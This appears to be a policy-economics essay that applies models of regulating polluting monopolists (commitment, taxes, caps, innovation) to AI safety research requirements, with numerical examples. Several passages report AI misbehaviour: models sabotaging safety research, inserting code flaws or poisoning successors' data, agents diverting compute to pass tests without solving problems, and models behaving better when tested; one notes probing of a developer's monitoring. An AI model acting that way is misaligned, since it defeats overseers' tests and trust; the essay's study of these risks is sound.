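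When marginal damage is rising and the regulator commits to a tax of $41.70, the firm abates and produces too little. It removes 17 units of emissions when the optimum is 24.5, and sells 28 units when the optimum is about 37. If the regulator does not commit, the firm raises its abatement to 21 units to bring the tax down to $30.62, and it sells 34 units because the tax is lower. Both changes bring the firm closer to the optimum, although it makes them out of self-interest.

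When marginal damage is constant and the firm uses filters, its abatement doesn't affect the later tax. The government wants 38 units sold however good the filters are, and sets a $22 tax to achieve this. The tax gives the firm little incentive to abate, so it removes only 9 units of emissions when it should remove 24. Commitment is better here because the firm otherwise abates too little, whereas in the 1998 result it was better because the firm otherwise abated too much.

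The advantage of commitment in the filter example disappears if marginal damage rises by more than about 8% when emissions double from their ideal level, with the ideal outcome unchanged. Few kinds of pollution are likely to have marginal damage that close to constant over a wide range of emissions.

### Taxes and caps

A regulator can also cap the firm's total emissions, which Moner-Colonques and Rubio call a standard. They find that a cap leads to the same output, abatement and welfare as a tax if the regulator commits. Without commitment, a cap does worse than a tax in both of their main examples.

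| Policy | Abatement, rising damage | Welfare, % of optimum | Abatement, constant damage | Welfare, % of optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimum | 24.5 | 100 | 24 | 100 |
| Tax or cap, with commitment | 16.7 | 94 | 18.2 | 92 |
| Tax, without commitment | 20.8 | 99 | 8.8 | 80 |
| Cap, without commitment | 14 | 90 | 0 | 50 |

Abating more lowers a later tax but tightens a later cap, so a firm that expects a cap has a reason to abate less. If its filters are poor, a tight cap would force it to cut output, so the regulator sets a looser one to keep customers from going without the product. In the constant-damage example, the regulator wants 38 units sold, so it caps emissions at 28 if the firm removes 10 units of emissions and at 38 if it removes none. The firm sells 38 units either way, so it gains nothing by paying for filters and installs none.

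The monopolist also gains when the regulator can't commit in advance. With constant damage and a cap, it earns $2,280, compared with $1,474 when the regulator can commit. It therefore has a reason to oppose any law that would bind the regulator.

These rankings assume that pollution is a more serious problem than underproduction. If damage is low enough that the unregulated monopolist produces too little, welfare can be higher when the regulator does not commit, even under a cap, because its later leniency helps correct the shortage.

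### Standards that tighten after innovation

Many pollution rules limit emissions per unit of output, such as nitrogen oxides per gallon of petrol. *The strategic use of innovation to influence regulatory standards* (Puller, 2006) studies what happens when a regulator announces such a standard, sees what technology firms develop, and then revises it. If a firm's research lowers the cost of meeting the standard, the regulator will tighten the standard, and the firm will lose part of its gain.

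In Puller's example, the ideal standard would cut a monopolist's emissions per unit by 93%. If the regulator can commit to a standard, it requires a 90% cut, the firm does two-thirds of the ideal amount of research, and society gets 98% of the benefit that regulation could bring. If the regulator can't commit, the firm does no research and the regulator settles for a 77% cut. Society still gets 83% of the possible benefit, because the firm can meet that standard with existing technology, though at a higher cost.

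Competition changes the result because each of two firms selling the same product may want a tighter standard if it can meet that standard more cheaply than its rival. Puller calls this the raise-rivals'-cost effect. In the example with two identical firms, this effect gives society 99% of the possible benefit without commitment. But a firm gains this advantage only if it can keep its technology to itself. When four-fifths of each firm's improvement spills over to its rival, neither does any research.

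Puller describes a company that seems to have used innovation to tighten a rule. In 1991 Unocal, an oil refiner, showed California's air regulator that it could make cleaner petrol fairly cheaply. Unocal did not tell the regulator that it had applied for a patent, and the regulator adopted standards that overlapped with it. Courts later allowed Unocal to collect 5.75 cents a gallon from refiners that infringed the patent. The cleaner petrol was a benefit, but Unocal had also steered the rule towards petrol that its rivals would have to pay it to make.

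Results for markets with more than one firm are mixed. *To Commit or Not to Commit* finds that its monopoly result also holds for a few firms but can reverse when there are many. As the number of firms approaches infinity, commitment stops mattering, presumably because no single firm can affect the tax. *The timing of environmental policy in a duopolistic market* (Moner-Colonques and Rubio, 2015) finds that, with two firms and a tax, a lack of commitment can raise welfare if clean technology is relatively inefficient but otherwise lowers it.

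A regulator that cannot promise a particular standard may still be able to make a useful threat. *Innovation Under the Threat of Stricter Environmental Standards* argues that in some circumstances the best policy is to regulate with some probability instead of with certainty. The paper finds such a threat credible because the government would have no reason to renegotiate it later.

### Investing too much or too little

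A firm may also invest to grow rather than to become cleaner. *Time Consistency and Investment Incentives in Environmental Policy* (Dijkstra, 2002) begins with Amsterdam's Schiphol airport, which the Dutch government gave an annual noise quota in the 1990s. The airport scheduled so many flights that it had used up the quota by October. Closing it for the rest of the year was not a credible option, so the government tolerated the breach.

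In Dijkstra's analysis, extra capacity makes each unit of output more valuable to the firm, and marginal damage rises with output. If the regulator limits output but can't commit in advance, the firm builds too much because the regulator will let a larger plant produce more. If the regulator taxes output instead, again without commitment, the firm builds too little because a larger plant will face a higher tax. With commitment, either policy reaches the optimum as long as the firm can build a plant of any size. In the Petrakis and Xepapadeas papers, by contrast, abatement lowers the later tax.

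Suppose the qth unit of output does $q of damage and is worth $(100 − q) to the firm without a new plant and $(140 − q) with one. Society gains from the plant if it costs less than $2,400. If the regulator can't commit to a limit or tax rate in advance, a firm under an output limit would build the plant at any cost up to $3,600, because it could then produce more and would pay for none of the damage. A firm facing a tax would build it only if it cost less than $1,200, because the tax would rise from $50 to $70 on every unit, including those it would have produced without the plant.

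Here the new plant comes in only one size, and commitment may no longer be best under a tax. Suppose the plant costs $2,600. It should not be built, and without commitment the firm doesn't build it, because it fears the $70 tax. If the government committed to the ideal $50 tax, the firm would build. To prevent that, the government would have to set the tax above $55, which would also reduce output from the existing plant. The loss is only about 1% of welfare, but it shows that binding the regulator to a promise can do harm.

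Dijkstra uses such cases to explain when a lack of commitment can help. The policy the regulator would commit to must fall short of the optimum, usually because the regulator has one instrument for two problems. The firm must also be large enough to influence the policy set later. If the firm can't influence that policy, the regulator could commit in advance to what it would have done anyway, so commitment can't be worse. These conditions are necessary but not sufficient, since both hold in the 1998 model and commitment is still better there.

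### Pollution that accumulates

All these models treat damage as a one-time event. But carbon dioxide and many toxic metals build up, so this year's harm depends on decades of emissions. A firm that cleans up its production this year hardly changes the stock of pollution it has already emitted, so marginal damage is nearly constant within a year even if it rises steeply over a century.

That restores some of the value of commitment. Suppose marginal damage is proportional to the total stock. In the filter example, a one-year comparison then favours commitment once the stock from earlier years exceeds about twelve years of ideal emissions. With a smaller stock, the firm still has enough influence over the tax for the lack of commitment to help.

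The comparison leaves out the future. A patient firm has an incentive to cut pollution now so that both the stock of pollution and the tax are lower later, and a one-year model cannot include this incentive. A promise about pollution that lasts for decades would also have to bind future governments, so commitment is least credible for this kind of pollution, even though it is most valuable there.

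### Setting or paying for the research

A regulator could avoid the commitment problem by deciding the amount of abatement itself. Dijkstra notes that it can sometimes do this by refusing a licence. Until March 1993, a Dutch firm could get a building licence and start work before it had an environmental licence, which put pressure on environmental officials to approve the plant. A new law then required the authorities to issue both licences together. But firms don't need licences for many investments, such as research, and a firm that does need one may understate its costs or overstate its benefits.

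Suppose that in Moner-Colonques and Rubio's examples the regulator sets abatement directly and leaves the price to the monopolist. If marginal damage is constant, the regulator should require the optimal 24 units of abatement. Welfare is then 96% of the optimum, because the firm still sells 49 units when it should sell 38, but that is better than the 92% under a committed tax. If marginal damage rises, the regulator should require a third more abatement than the optimum to make up for the excess output. Welfare is then 89% of the optimum, lower than under any of the taxes in the table. As in the earlier numerical model of a developer, controlling research alone can leave the wrong number of people using the product.

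If the regulator can also use a tax to correct output, it can reach the optimum. It doesn't need to commit to the tax in advance, because by the time it sets the tax the firm has already done the required research and can't withhold any. With rising damage, for example, the regulator would require 24.5 units of abatement and then set a tax of $24.50. This is well below the marginal damage of $61.25 because the tax only has to correct output.

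A subsidy can replace the requirement. If the regulator commits to the same $24.50 tax, it has to pay 60% of the firm's abatement cost. If it sets the tax after the firm abates, 27% is enough, because the firm also abates to lower the tax. With constant damage the firm has no such motive, and the right subsidy is 63% in either case. Without any tax, a partial subsidy would achieve nothing, as with the seller in the earlier subscription example.

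Moner-Colonques and Rubio describe another way to reach the optimum, by taxing emissions at their full damage and subsidising output to offset market power. The tax gives the firm the right incentive to abate, so the state doesn't need to pay for research. With rising damage, however, the firm would receive $36.75 for every unit it sold, and the state would pay the firm about $600 more than it collected in tax. A low tax with a 60% research subsidy would cost the state $150, while a requirement with a low tax would bring in $300. These transfers don't affect total surplus, but they would matter a great deal to the politicians who had to defend them.

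All these solutions require the regulator to know the right amount of abatement. A tax equal to the damage requires it to know only the damage, and lets the firm find the cheapest way to reduce that damage. With a subsidy, the regulator must also decide which spending qualifies, as discussed earlier, though this is easy when the spending is on a filter.

### Monopolists with a social objective

Some firms pursue aims other than profit alone, perhaps because a public body owns them or their founders wrote another aim into their rules. The regulation they need depends on whose interests they take into account.

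A monopolist that cared about its customers as much as its profit would sell at cost in the filter examples. With no tax, it would do no abatement and sell 98 units instead of 49, which would double its pollution. But it would also be easier to regulate, because it would not be using its market power. A committed tax equal to the damage would bring both its output and its abatement to the optimum, without a subsidy or a second instrument.

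For a customer-minded firm, the regulator's lack of commitment no longer helps. An ordinary monopolist's attempts to lower the tax were useful only because they partly corrected its tendency to sell too little. With rising damage, the customer-minded firm still abates too much to lower the later tax, and welfare is about 99% of the optimum, compared with 100% if the regulator commits. With constant damage, the firm reaches the optimum whether or not the regulator commits.

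A monopolist might instead care about pollution as much as about profit, but not about its customers. Without regulation, it would act like an ordinary monopolist that paid a tax equal to the damage. It would therefore sell too little, which is the problem Buchanan identified. Welfare would still reach 93% of the optimum with rising damage and 90% with constant damage, far more than under an unregulated ordinary monopolist. Regulators would then do more good by persuading it to increase sales than by asking it for more abatement.

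Only a firm that cared fully about both groups would need no regulation. The regulator would also have to be sure that the firm's concern was sincere, since a firm can claim to care before the regulator sets a rule and stop caring afterwards.

### Delegating to a stricter or laxer regulator

A government that can't commit to a policy might get a similar result by appointing someone whose own views favour that policy. Dijkstra suggests leaving environmental policy to an agency whose staff care more about the environment than the government does, and so are less inclined to give way once a firm has invested. Voters could do the same by electing a government greener than themselves.

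In the filter example with constant damage and a tax, an agency that counted each $60 of damage as $72 would set the tax at about $45 after the firm had invested. The firm would foresee this and behave exactly as if the government had committed itself to that tax, and welfare would rise from 80% to 92% of the optimum. With rising damage and a tax, a biased agency would add almost nothing, because an unbiased one already achieves 99% of the optimum.

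A modest bias has less effect under caps. With constant damage, an agency that counted the $60 as $70 would allow fewer sales, but the firm would still not abate any emissions, and welfare would fall from 50% to 47% of the optimum. The firm would remove all its emissions only if the agency counted the damage as more than about $85, and welfare would then reach 90%. With rising damage, the best agency would exaggerate the damage by about a third, but this would raise welfare only from 90% to 91%.

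A laxer agency can be better when the problem is too little investment in capacity. In the example of the new plant, a tax set after the investment leads the firm to refuse any plant costing more than $1,200, although plants costing up to $2,400 are worthwhile. If the agency counted only half the damage, the firm would build plants costing up to about $2,130, but the agency would then allow too much output. If the agency limited output instead of taxing it, the firm would build too readily, and the government would want a stricter agency.

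The right bias therefore depends on the policy the agency will use and the kind of investment it regulates. A government would have to know both before choosing its officials, and an official's bias is harder to adjust than a tax rate. The agency may also know more than the government that appointed it. In *What's the damage?*, Voss and Lingens find that a government that relies on information from officials with their own political motives may have to reward a greener official for reporting honestly.

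Elections can also undermine delegation. Dijkstra points out that a government expecting a greener successor may approve projects that pollute too much even by its own standards, to frustrate the successor's plans. Firms may likewise hurry to invest before stricter officials take office.

### Results and assumptions

Most of the models behind these results assume that the regulator wants to maximise total surplus and knows the firm's costs, the demand for its product and the damage from its pollution. They also treat the result of abatement spending as certain. The table lists the main findings. Those on direct control of abatement are calculated from Moner-Colonques and Rubio's examples.

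| Source | What the firm can change | Marginal damage | Policy | Best for welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buchanan, Barnett | Output; in Barnett also abatement | Constant or rising | Tax | A tax below the damage |
| Petrakis and Xepapadeas, 1998 | Emissions per unit, output | Constant | Tax | Commitment |
| *To Commit or Not to Commit*, 2001 | Filters, output | Rising | Tax | No commitment with one or a few firms; can reverse with many |
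| Moner-Colonques and Rubio | Filters, output | Rising | Cap on emissions | Commitment |
| Moner-Colonques and Rubio | Filters, output | Constant and high | Tax or cap | Commitment |
| Puller | Cost of meeting the standard, output | Constant | Limit on emissions per unit | Commitment for a monopolist; little difference with two identical firms |
| Dijkstra | Capacity of any size | Rising | Tax or output limit | Commitment, which reaches the optimum |
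| Dijkstra | One plant of fixed size | Rising | Tax | Depends on the cost of the plant |
| Calculation | Output | Constant | Regulator sets abatement only | 96% of the optimum |
| Calculation | Output | Rising | Regulator sets abatement only | 89% of the optimum |
| Calculation | Output | Constant or rising | Regulator sets abatement, then a tax | The optimum, without commitment |

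## How far the pollution results apply to AI

A polluting monopolist and a dominant AI developer both sell a product that harms outsiders, and both can pay to make it less harmful. The table shows which parts of the two cases correspond and where they differ.

| Pollution | AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions | Expected external harm: the chance of each failure times its cost to outsiders | No meter can record a chance |
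| Cleaner technology | Safety research | Can also make a model more capable |
| Filters | Monitoring of a model's answers and actions | Must keep up with new models every few months |
| Output | Deployment | Developers also use their models themselves |
| Emission tax | Liability, or a charge on use | Liability comes after the harm, and a charge on use doesn't fall when a model becomes safer |

Governments can reduce pollution by getting firms to use existing methods or by encouraging research into better ones. *On the Implications of Technological Innovation for Environmental Policy* (Parry, 2001) compares the benefits of the two. If only a 10% cut in emissions is worthwhile with existing methods, research that halves the cost of cuts within ten years adds about three times the benefit of using those methods. It adds only 80% as much if a 60% cut is already worthwhile, and about 16% as much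 if halving the cost takes 40 years.

By analogy, research matters most for AI dangers that current methods hardly reduce, such as models that deceive their developers, and then only if it produces results soon. Where good safeguards exist, getting every developer to use them may matter more than doing more research.

### Measuring the harm

Nobody can measure the chance of an AI catastrophe the way an inspector can measure emissions from a chimney. Suppose a developer's systems have a 1% chance of causing a disaster each year, and research would halve it. The chance of getting through 50 years without a disaster would be 61% without the research and 78% with it, so even a disaster-free 50 years would hardly show whether the research had worked.

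Officials would therefore have to tax something else. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) mentions electricity, carbon emissions, computing operations and tokens (the small pieces of text that models produce). In *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, Faivre and Cen (2026) also consider taxes on profits and on AI services, and discuss the problems of measuring the taxed activity and of companies moving it elsewhere.

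None of these quantities falls just because a developer makes its models safer. In the earlier single-developer example, suppose each subscription does $80 of harm and the developer bears none of it. The best fixed charge on use, $60 a subscription, cuts sales from 50 million to 20 million and turns a loss of $250 million a year into a surplus of $200 million, but the developer still does no research. If the regulator also required the right amount of research and lowered the charge to about $47, surplus would reach the optimum of $267 million.

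If the harm were only $40, any charge on use would lower surplus, as Buchanan warned for a polluting monopolist. Liability rewards safety research only for harm that a court can trace to the developer and that the developer can pay for.

### Sudden and irreversible harm

A government that sets a pollution tax too low can usually raise it after seeing the damage. It could correct a charge for frequent, limited AI failures in the same way, but not a charge for an irreversible disaster. *Racing to Ruin* considers a disaster that permanently ends every company's payoffs, so a fine due afterwards would deter nobody, and a regulator would have to charge in advance. If a disaster costing $200 billion had a 1% chance of happening each year, the right charge would be $2 billion a year. But an official who could not rule out a 0.5% or 2% chance could equally defend $1 billion or $4 billion.

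In the same analysis, the danger comes from advancing the technology and disappears once every company has stopped. The main question is then how far a developer advances the technology, not how many customers it has. When companies can observe one another perfectly, competition never leads them to stop earlier than a monopolist would.

The pollution results on commitment depended on whether each further unit of emissions did more damage than the last. For a disaster that can happen only once, each further source of risk adds less to the total than the last. If 100 AI systems each have an independent 1% chance of causing it, the first adds a full percentage point to the total risk and the hundredth adds only 0.37 points. When the total risk is small, marginal damage is nearly constant.

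Welfare in the pollution models was higher when the regulator could commit to a tax, if marginal damage was constant. When marginal damage falls as pollution rises, a firm that installs filters faces a higher tax later, so it has a reason to install fewer. The case for leaving the tax undecided therefore looks weak for a one-off disaster. It may be stronger for smaller harms that accumulate, if society can absorb a few failures more easily than many.

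### Harm before any sale

A factory that sells nothing has little reason to run, but an AI developer has good reasons to run a model it hasn't released, because the model can help build the next one. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026) warn in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that a faulty or compromised model could manipulate safety research, add security flaws to code or poison its successors' training data. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face also involved an unreleased model.

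A limit on sales does not contain these dangers, and could increase them if the developer used the spare chips for internal research. In the earlier example, a product that did $140 of harm per subscription should not have been sold at all, so safety research was worth nothing. But suppose internal use did as much harm as 10 million subscriptions, or $1.4 billion a year. Spending $12.5 million on safety research would prevent $25 million of that harm, and further research would cost more than the harm it prevented. Almost all the harm would remain unless the regulator also limited internal use.

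Regulators see little of how developers use their own models internally. California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI, requires developers to assess catastrophic risks from internal use and submit quarterly summaries, but doesn't specify what they must disclose about that use. Charnock and colleagues suggest reporting how much of a developer's internal computing goes to these models, how long the models work without human direction, and what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. Regulators could use such figures to see where the danger is growing, but not how large it is.

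### Safety research that raises capability or deployment

Safety research can change what an AI developer chooses to build or release, whereas a factory with a better filter still makes the same product. When people respond to better safety by taking more risk, economists call it risk compensation. Peltzman, for example, found in 1975 that drivers responded to safer cars by driving more dangerously.

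*Notes on risk compensation*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, works through the simplest case. Outsiders do an amount S of safety research, and a single laboratory then chooses C, how capable its AI is or how widely to deploy it. The chance of avoiding catastrophe is e^(−C/S). The laboratory values a safe outcome at C + k, where k is how much better life without AI is than the catastrophe. Its best choice is C = S − k.

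If k is 1, doubling the research from 2 to 4 leads the laboratory to raise C from 1 to 3, and the chance of avoiding catastrophe falls from 61% to 47%. If k is 0, that chance stays at 37% however much research anyone does.

These results apply only if the laboratory is holding back because of the danger. If it could not raise C above 1 regardless of the danger, the same doubling would improve the odds from 61% to 78%. The post's author thought safety concerns were not holding developers back much at the time, but expected this to change. That change had begun by late 2026, as OpenAI's delay of GPT-6.1 Astra showed. Better safeguards would presumably bring that release forward, which could still be good for society because the benefits of having it earlier may exceed the remaining risk.

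*Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* describes a similar problem among competing companies, whose systems can remain just as risky even after they all learn of a cheap safety breakthrough. The model predicts that companies will offset less of the safety gain when they are already close to the best performance they can achieve.

Safety research can also increase the danger of misuse. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that some methods for making AI do what people want would also help people who want to cause a catastrophe. It proposes looking for methods that prevent an AI takeover without giving anyone such fine control over AI. A regulator that valued all work on controlling models equally would miss this difference.

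### What regulators and developers know

Unlike the regulator in most of the pollution models, officials regulating AI can't be sure what research costs or achieves. Developers usually know more, but they may not know much either. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield point out in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that a company with inaccurate information about its own product won't make it as safe as its customers want. Trout notes that many experts doubt small improvements to current methods will be enough as AI becomes more capable.

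Outsiders sometimes find problems that developers miss. Charnock and colleagues describe how a researcher at METR, which evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses.

A regulator that misjudges the cost of research does more damage by requiring too much of it than by requiring too little. In the single-developer example with no liability, the right amount of research cuts the harm by $12.50 a subscription, for a net gain of about $310 million a year. If the regulator thinks research costs twice as much as it does, it will require a cut of $6.25 and still secure three-quarters of that gain. If it thinks research costs half as much as it does, it will require a cut of $25, and there will be no net gain because the research will cost as much as it saves.

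Automating AI research could widen the gap between what developers can build and what anyone knows about its safety. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) suggests that automation may speed up safety research less than capability research, because safety is harder to measure.

### Verification and wages

Firms that use AI can also spend money on checking it. In Pinter's *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026), firms give computing capacity to AI agents, which may divert some of it from useful work to an unauthorised task. For example, an agent might use it to pass tests without solving the problem behind them. The more capacity agents divert across the whole economy, the higher the chance of a loss that destroys part of everyone's income.

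When every firm spends more on verification, part of the benefit disappears:

1. Hidden tests and similar checks make it harder for agents to get credit for sham work, so they do more useful work.
2. Firms want more employees to work alongside the agents.
3. The number of workers is fixed, so wages rise.
4. Higher wages make further useful AI work less profitable.
5. The agents value the firm's profit as well as their test scores, so they return to some of the diversion.

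Diversion still falls overall, but by less than each firm expects, because no firm allows for its rivals' effect on wages. If diversion carried no shared risk, firms would spend too much on verification, and if they all cut that spending slightly, welfare would rise. With a shared risk, more verification also makes a loss less likely, and Pinter finds that this benefit may or may not outweigh the wage effect.

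Moving money from AI capacity to verification avoids the problem. Firms then have less computing capacity, but the agents use a larger share of it for useful work. At first, useful output and wages stay the same while diversion falls. The chance of a shared loss then falls, which makes useful work more attractive to the agents. In Pinter's numerical example, firms start with 37% of capacity diverted and about 27% of their combined spending going to verification, and a small shift towards verification raises welfare.

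This result assumes many small firms and agents whose test scores don't suffer in a shared loss. It also assumes that the shared risk doesn't encourage so much diversion that the two keep increasing each other. It applies to a small shift that all firms make together, starting from the spending that maximises their own profits. Pinter warns that a subsidy for verification would need a separate calculation, because firms might not cut spending on capacity to fund the extra verification.

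The model has no dominant AI developer, and each firm's verification improves only its own agents, so applying the result to safety research is conjecture. The wage effect would probably be small for research that prevents rare misuse without making AI more productive.

Pinter also tests a charge on AI capacity, which officials could measure more easily than risk. In an example with two sectors, agents divert 61% of capacity in the first and 0.25% in the second. A small charge on the first sector raises welfare. A charge on the second lowers it, because more AI in that sector draws agents in the first back to useful work. Applying the same charge to both sectors raises welfare.

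### Research to soften later rules

Safety research makes each use of an AI model less harmful, much as cleaner technology did in Petrakis and Xepapadeas's 1998 pollution model. Like their paper, the next table compares a regulator that commits to a policy in advance with one that sets it after seeing the research. It uses the single-developer example with $80 of harm per subscription and no liability.

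| Policy | Research spending | Subscriptions | Surplus a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 50 million | −$250 million |
| Charge or sales limit, fixed in advance | 0 | 20 million | $200 million |
| Charge, set after research | $800 million | 40 million | 0 |
| Sales limit, set after research | $200 million | 30 million | $250 million |
| Optimum | $89 million | 27 million | $267 million |

With a later charge, the developer does far too much research. The research lowers the charge on every subscription from $60 to $20, but its cost uses up the entire benefit to society. A later sales limit works much better. Research leads the regulator to allow more sales, but the developer has to lower its price to make them, so it gains less from each further improvement.

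If the harm were $40, the regulator would have no reason to charge for use or limit sales, even before the research. With no rule to soften, the developer would do no research.

The regulator must also be able to tell whether the research worked. If it wrongly believed the harm had fallen by $10, it would raise the sales limit from 20 million to 30 million. Surplus would then fall from $200 million to $150 million, before counting the cost of the research. Because nobody can directly measure the chance of a rare disaster, a developer may find it cheaper to produce convincing evidence of safety than to make its models safer.

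*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) finds that well-placed standards can benefit both AI creators and the businesses that adapt their models. But in its model, the regulator sets the standard before anyone develops the technology, so developers can't use research to influence the standard.

A developer may also hold back a safety method if showing that it is cheap could lead the regulator to require it, as in Puller's pollution model. But the developer has reason to show its results if they will lead to looser limits on sales.

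The table applies the main pollution results to AI. "Derived" means the answer follows from the models or the invented example, not that anyone has observed it.

| Pollution result | Does it apply to AI? | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| A tax on a monopolist can lower welfare | Yes, if harm is moderate | Derived |
| A tax on emissions encourages cleaner technology | Not if the tax is on use; liability can have this effect | Derived |
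| A firm abates more to lower a later tax | Yes, if harm is severe and officials can check the research | Derived |
| A firm abates less before a later cap | No, the reverse holds for a limit on sales | Derived |
| Not committing helps if marginal damage rises | Doubtful for a one-off disaster | Conjecture |
| A monopolist holds back research that would tighten a standard | Plausible | Conjecture |
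| A firm builds too much capacity before a later output limit | Plausible for data centres | Conjecture |
| Setting abatement and then a tax reaches the optimum | Yes for harm from sales, not for harm from internal use | Derived |

### Hiding bad results

Research can also reveal that a product is more dangerous than the regulator thought. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) argues that commercial incentives may discourage companies from studying or publicising such dangers. It cites lawsuits over harm from AI products, but these don't show that any company suppressed research.

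The single-developer example shows when a developer would have a motive to do so. Suppose everyone expects each subscription to cause $80 of harm, and a test would show that the true figure is either $70 or $90, with equal probability. The regulator then adjusts its policy to the published result.

| Developer's yearly profit | Test shows $70 | No test | Test shows $90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charge on use | $900 million | $400 million | $100 million |
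| Limit on sales | $2.1 billion | $1.6 billion | $900 million |

If the developer must publish the result, the test raises its average profit by $100 million under a charge but lowers it by $100 million under a sales limit. A duty to publish could therefore discourage testing under a limit, even though the test is worth $50 million a year to society on average. If the developer can hide bad results, it gains $250 million on average under either policy by running the test and publishing only good results.

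A regulator that knew about the test would take a developer's silence about the result as a sign that it was bad. It therefore helps officials to know which tests a developer has run, and Charnock and colleagues want developers to disclose stress tests of safeguards, among other things. They expect most developers' concerns to be manageable if sensitive details go only to regulators and trusted outsiders, but concede that regulators might still object to what they learn.

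Participants in a workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) suggested safe harbours, which protect organisations from some consequences of reporting a danger before they have fixed it. Safe harbours should not protect a developer from the consequences of any harm the danger causes, because the developer would then have less reason to prevent that harm.

A developer with rivals may be more willing to publish bad news about its models. If it wants common rules to ease the race, it could help bring them about by publishing evidence of a danger that every company's models share. A developer without rivals does not have this reason to publish, so concealment may be a greater problem when one company dominates.

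## Requiring a level of safety research

Officials with full information could raise surplus in nearly all the earlier single-developer examples by requiring a minimum level of safety research. In practice, officials have to choose something they can measure and decide how much of it to require, and companies may respond in ways that undo the benefit.

### What a floor could fix

Whether a floor applies to money, computing power, staff or results, a developer could meet it without making its models safer.

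| What the law fixes | How officials could check it | How a developer could game it |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the research budget | Audited accounts | Relabel capability work, or overcharge the safety team for the company's own chips |
| Computing power | Logs of which jobs ran on which chips | Run large experiments of little value |
| Staff | Payroll and job descriptions | Change job titles, or hire people and give them no chips |
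| A safety result | Tests by officials or approved auditors | Train the model to pass the test |

Money is the easiest to audit because companies already keep accounts, but they have leeway in setting the internal prices behind those accounts. Suppose a safety team uses 1,000 of its company's chips for a year. If the company charges the team $2 an hour for each chip, the accounts show about $18 million of safety spending. At $6 an hour, they show about $53 million for the same research.

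The computing power used for safety research is harder to inflate, because a chip that runs a pointless safety experiment can't train the next product. How regulators define safety research still matters. OpenAI's new monitoring added about 20% to its computing needs, so a minimum that counted monitoring might require no new research. A minimum for computing power also neglects work that uses few chips, such as theory.

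If a law only sets a minimum number of safety staff, they may not have enough chips to do their work, which is what Jan Leike complained had happened to his team at OpenAI. Headcount will also become a worse measure of research effort as AI systems do more of the research. A law could require both staff and chips, which would make empty compliance more expensive, but meeting both requirements wouldn't show that the research is any good.

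Setting a minimum standard for results avoids that problem and leaves the developer free to find the cheapest method. But it works only for dangers that someone knows how to test for, and test results can be misleading. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to cut their emissions when they detected a laboratory test. An AI model might learn to behave better during tests without anyone intending it.

### A third of the research budget

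A group of leading AI scientists made the best-known proposal for a specific level in October 2023. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024), the version published in *Science* the following May, called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. Press material carried in Scimex's *How do we manage the 'extreme risks' posed by advanced AIs?* shortened this to a third of "their budgets", which for a company would also cover data centres and sales staff.

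The proposal was an appeal rather than a draft law, and the one-third figure was a judgement about priorities. Nobody had calculated that the last dollar spent to reach it would produce a dollar of benefit. One advantage of the figure is that the public could easily check it if companies published their spending.

In October 2023, an international meeting of AI scientists in Oxford, some of whom had signed an earlier appeal, asked developers to commit at least a third of their AI research and development to safety. In a CBS interview in 2025, Hinton suggested a third of computing power instead. CBS asked the main developers how much of their computing power went to safety research, and none gave a number.

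The change from budgets to computing power could matter, because a company may divide its money and its computing power between safety and capability research in very different proportions. In Gan's scenario, a developer uses 5% of its computing power for safety research and 50% for capability research. If it kept its total research the same, a rule that at least a third of research computing power go to safety would raise safety research to about 18% of all its computing power and cut capability research to about 37%. Part of the benefit would then come from slower capability research.

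A developer can also meet a required share in several ways. Suppose it spends $900 million on capability research and $100 million on safety research. It can raise safety's share of the total to a third by spending $350 million more on safety, cutting capability research by $700 million, or relabelling $233 million of capability research as safety research. Relabelling costs nothing, and the new label would be hard to disprove for work that serves both purposes, such as training a model to follow instructions more reliably.

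### Moving resources away from dangerous research

In August 2026 the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, published a proposal that targets dangerous research instead of the total amount of safety research. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, are mainly concerned with AI systems that do AI research, since these could speed up progress with little warning. Their plan for slowing down, should that become necessary, has two steps:

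1. Specify thresholds at which automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks.
2. If a developer passes one, give it incentives to move resources out of the riskiest research.

The resources could go to work that makes further automation safer, or to spreading the benefits of existing AI faster. With the second option, the policy could succeed without any increase in safety research. If a developer with a thousand researchers had 300 of them automating AI research and moved 200 of those to medical products, the danger would fall even though the safety team stayed the same size. A rule that at least a third of researchers work on safety would require 333 safety researchers but would let the remaining 667 do the most dangerous work available.

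The plan also places no burden on developers until one passes the threshold, which is sensible because the danger may never arise. But officials would have to rank research projects by risk, and companies would have a reason to describe dangerous projects as something else. Fist and colleagues are unsure that slowing down would do more good than harm, partly because the government might do it badly. They therefore want any policy to impose little burden if automation proves harmless, and to avoid putting more cautious developers at a disadvantage. A permanent one-third floor would be hard to reconcile with the first condition, but it could meet the second if it applied to every developer, because those already above it would not have to change anything.

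### What another unit of research is worth

To choose a required level of safety research, officials need to know what a little more research would achieve. Suppose a developer stops at 200 safety researchers. It may have run out of good ideas, or it may have good ideas that would mostly benefit outsiders. Officials couldn't tell which from the headcount, and the developer would have a reason to claim that the ideas had run out.

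The economist Martin Weitzman studied a version of this problem in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974). A regulator can fix a quantity, or it can fix a price and let the firm choose the quantity. Only the firm knows its costs, so fixing a price makes use of the firm's knowledge, but the regulator can't be sure what quantity the firm will choose.

For example, suppose officials expect 100 safety projects to be the right number, because the hundredth would be worth $100 million and cost $100 million. The true cost of each project is either $20 million higher or $20 million lower than they think, with equal probability, and only the developer knows which. The developer gains nothing from the research itself. Officials can require 100 projects or pay $100 million for each one. By Weitzman's formula, the average advantage of the price is

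σ²(c − b)/(2c²)

where σ² is the variance of the officials' error about costs, c is how much the cost of a further project rises with each one done, and b is how much its value falls. The price is better if c is larger than b, and the fixed quantity is better if b is larger.

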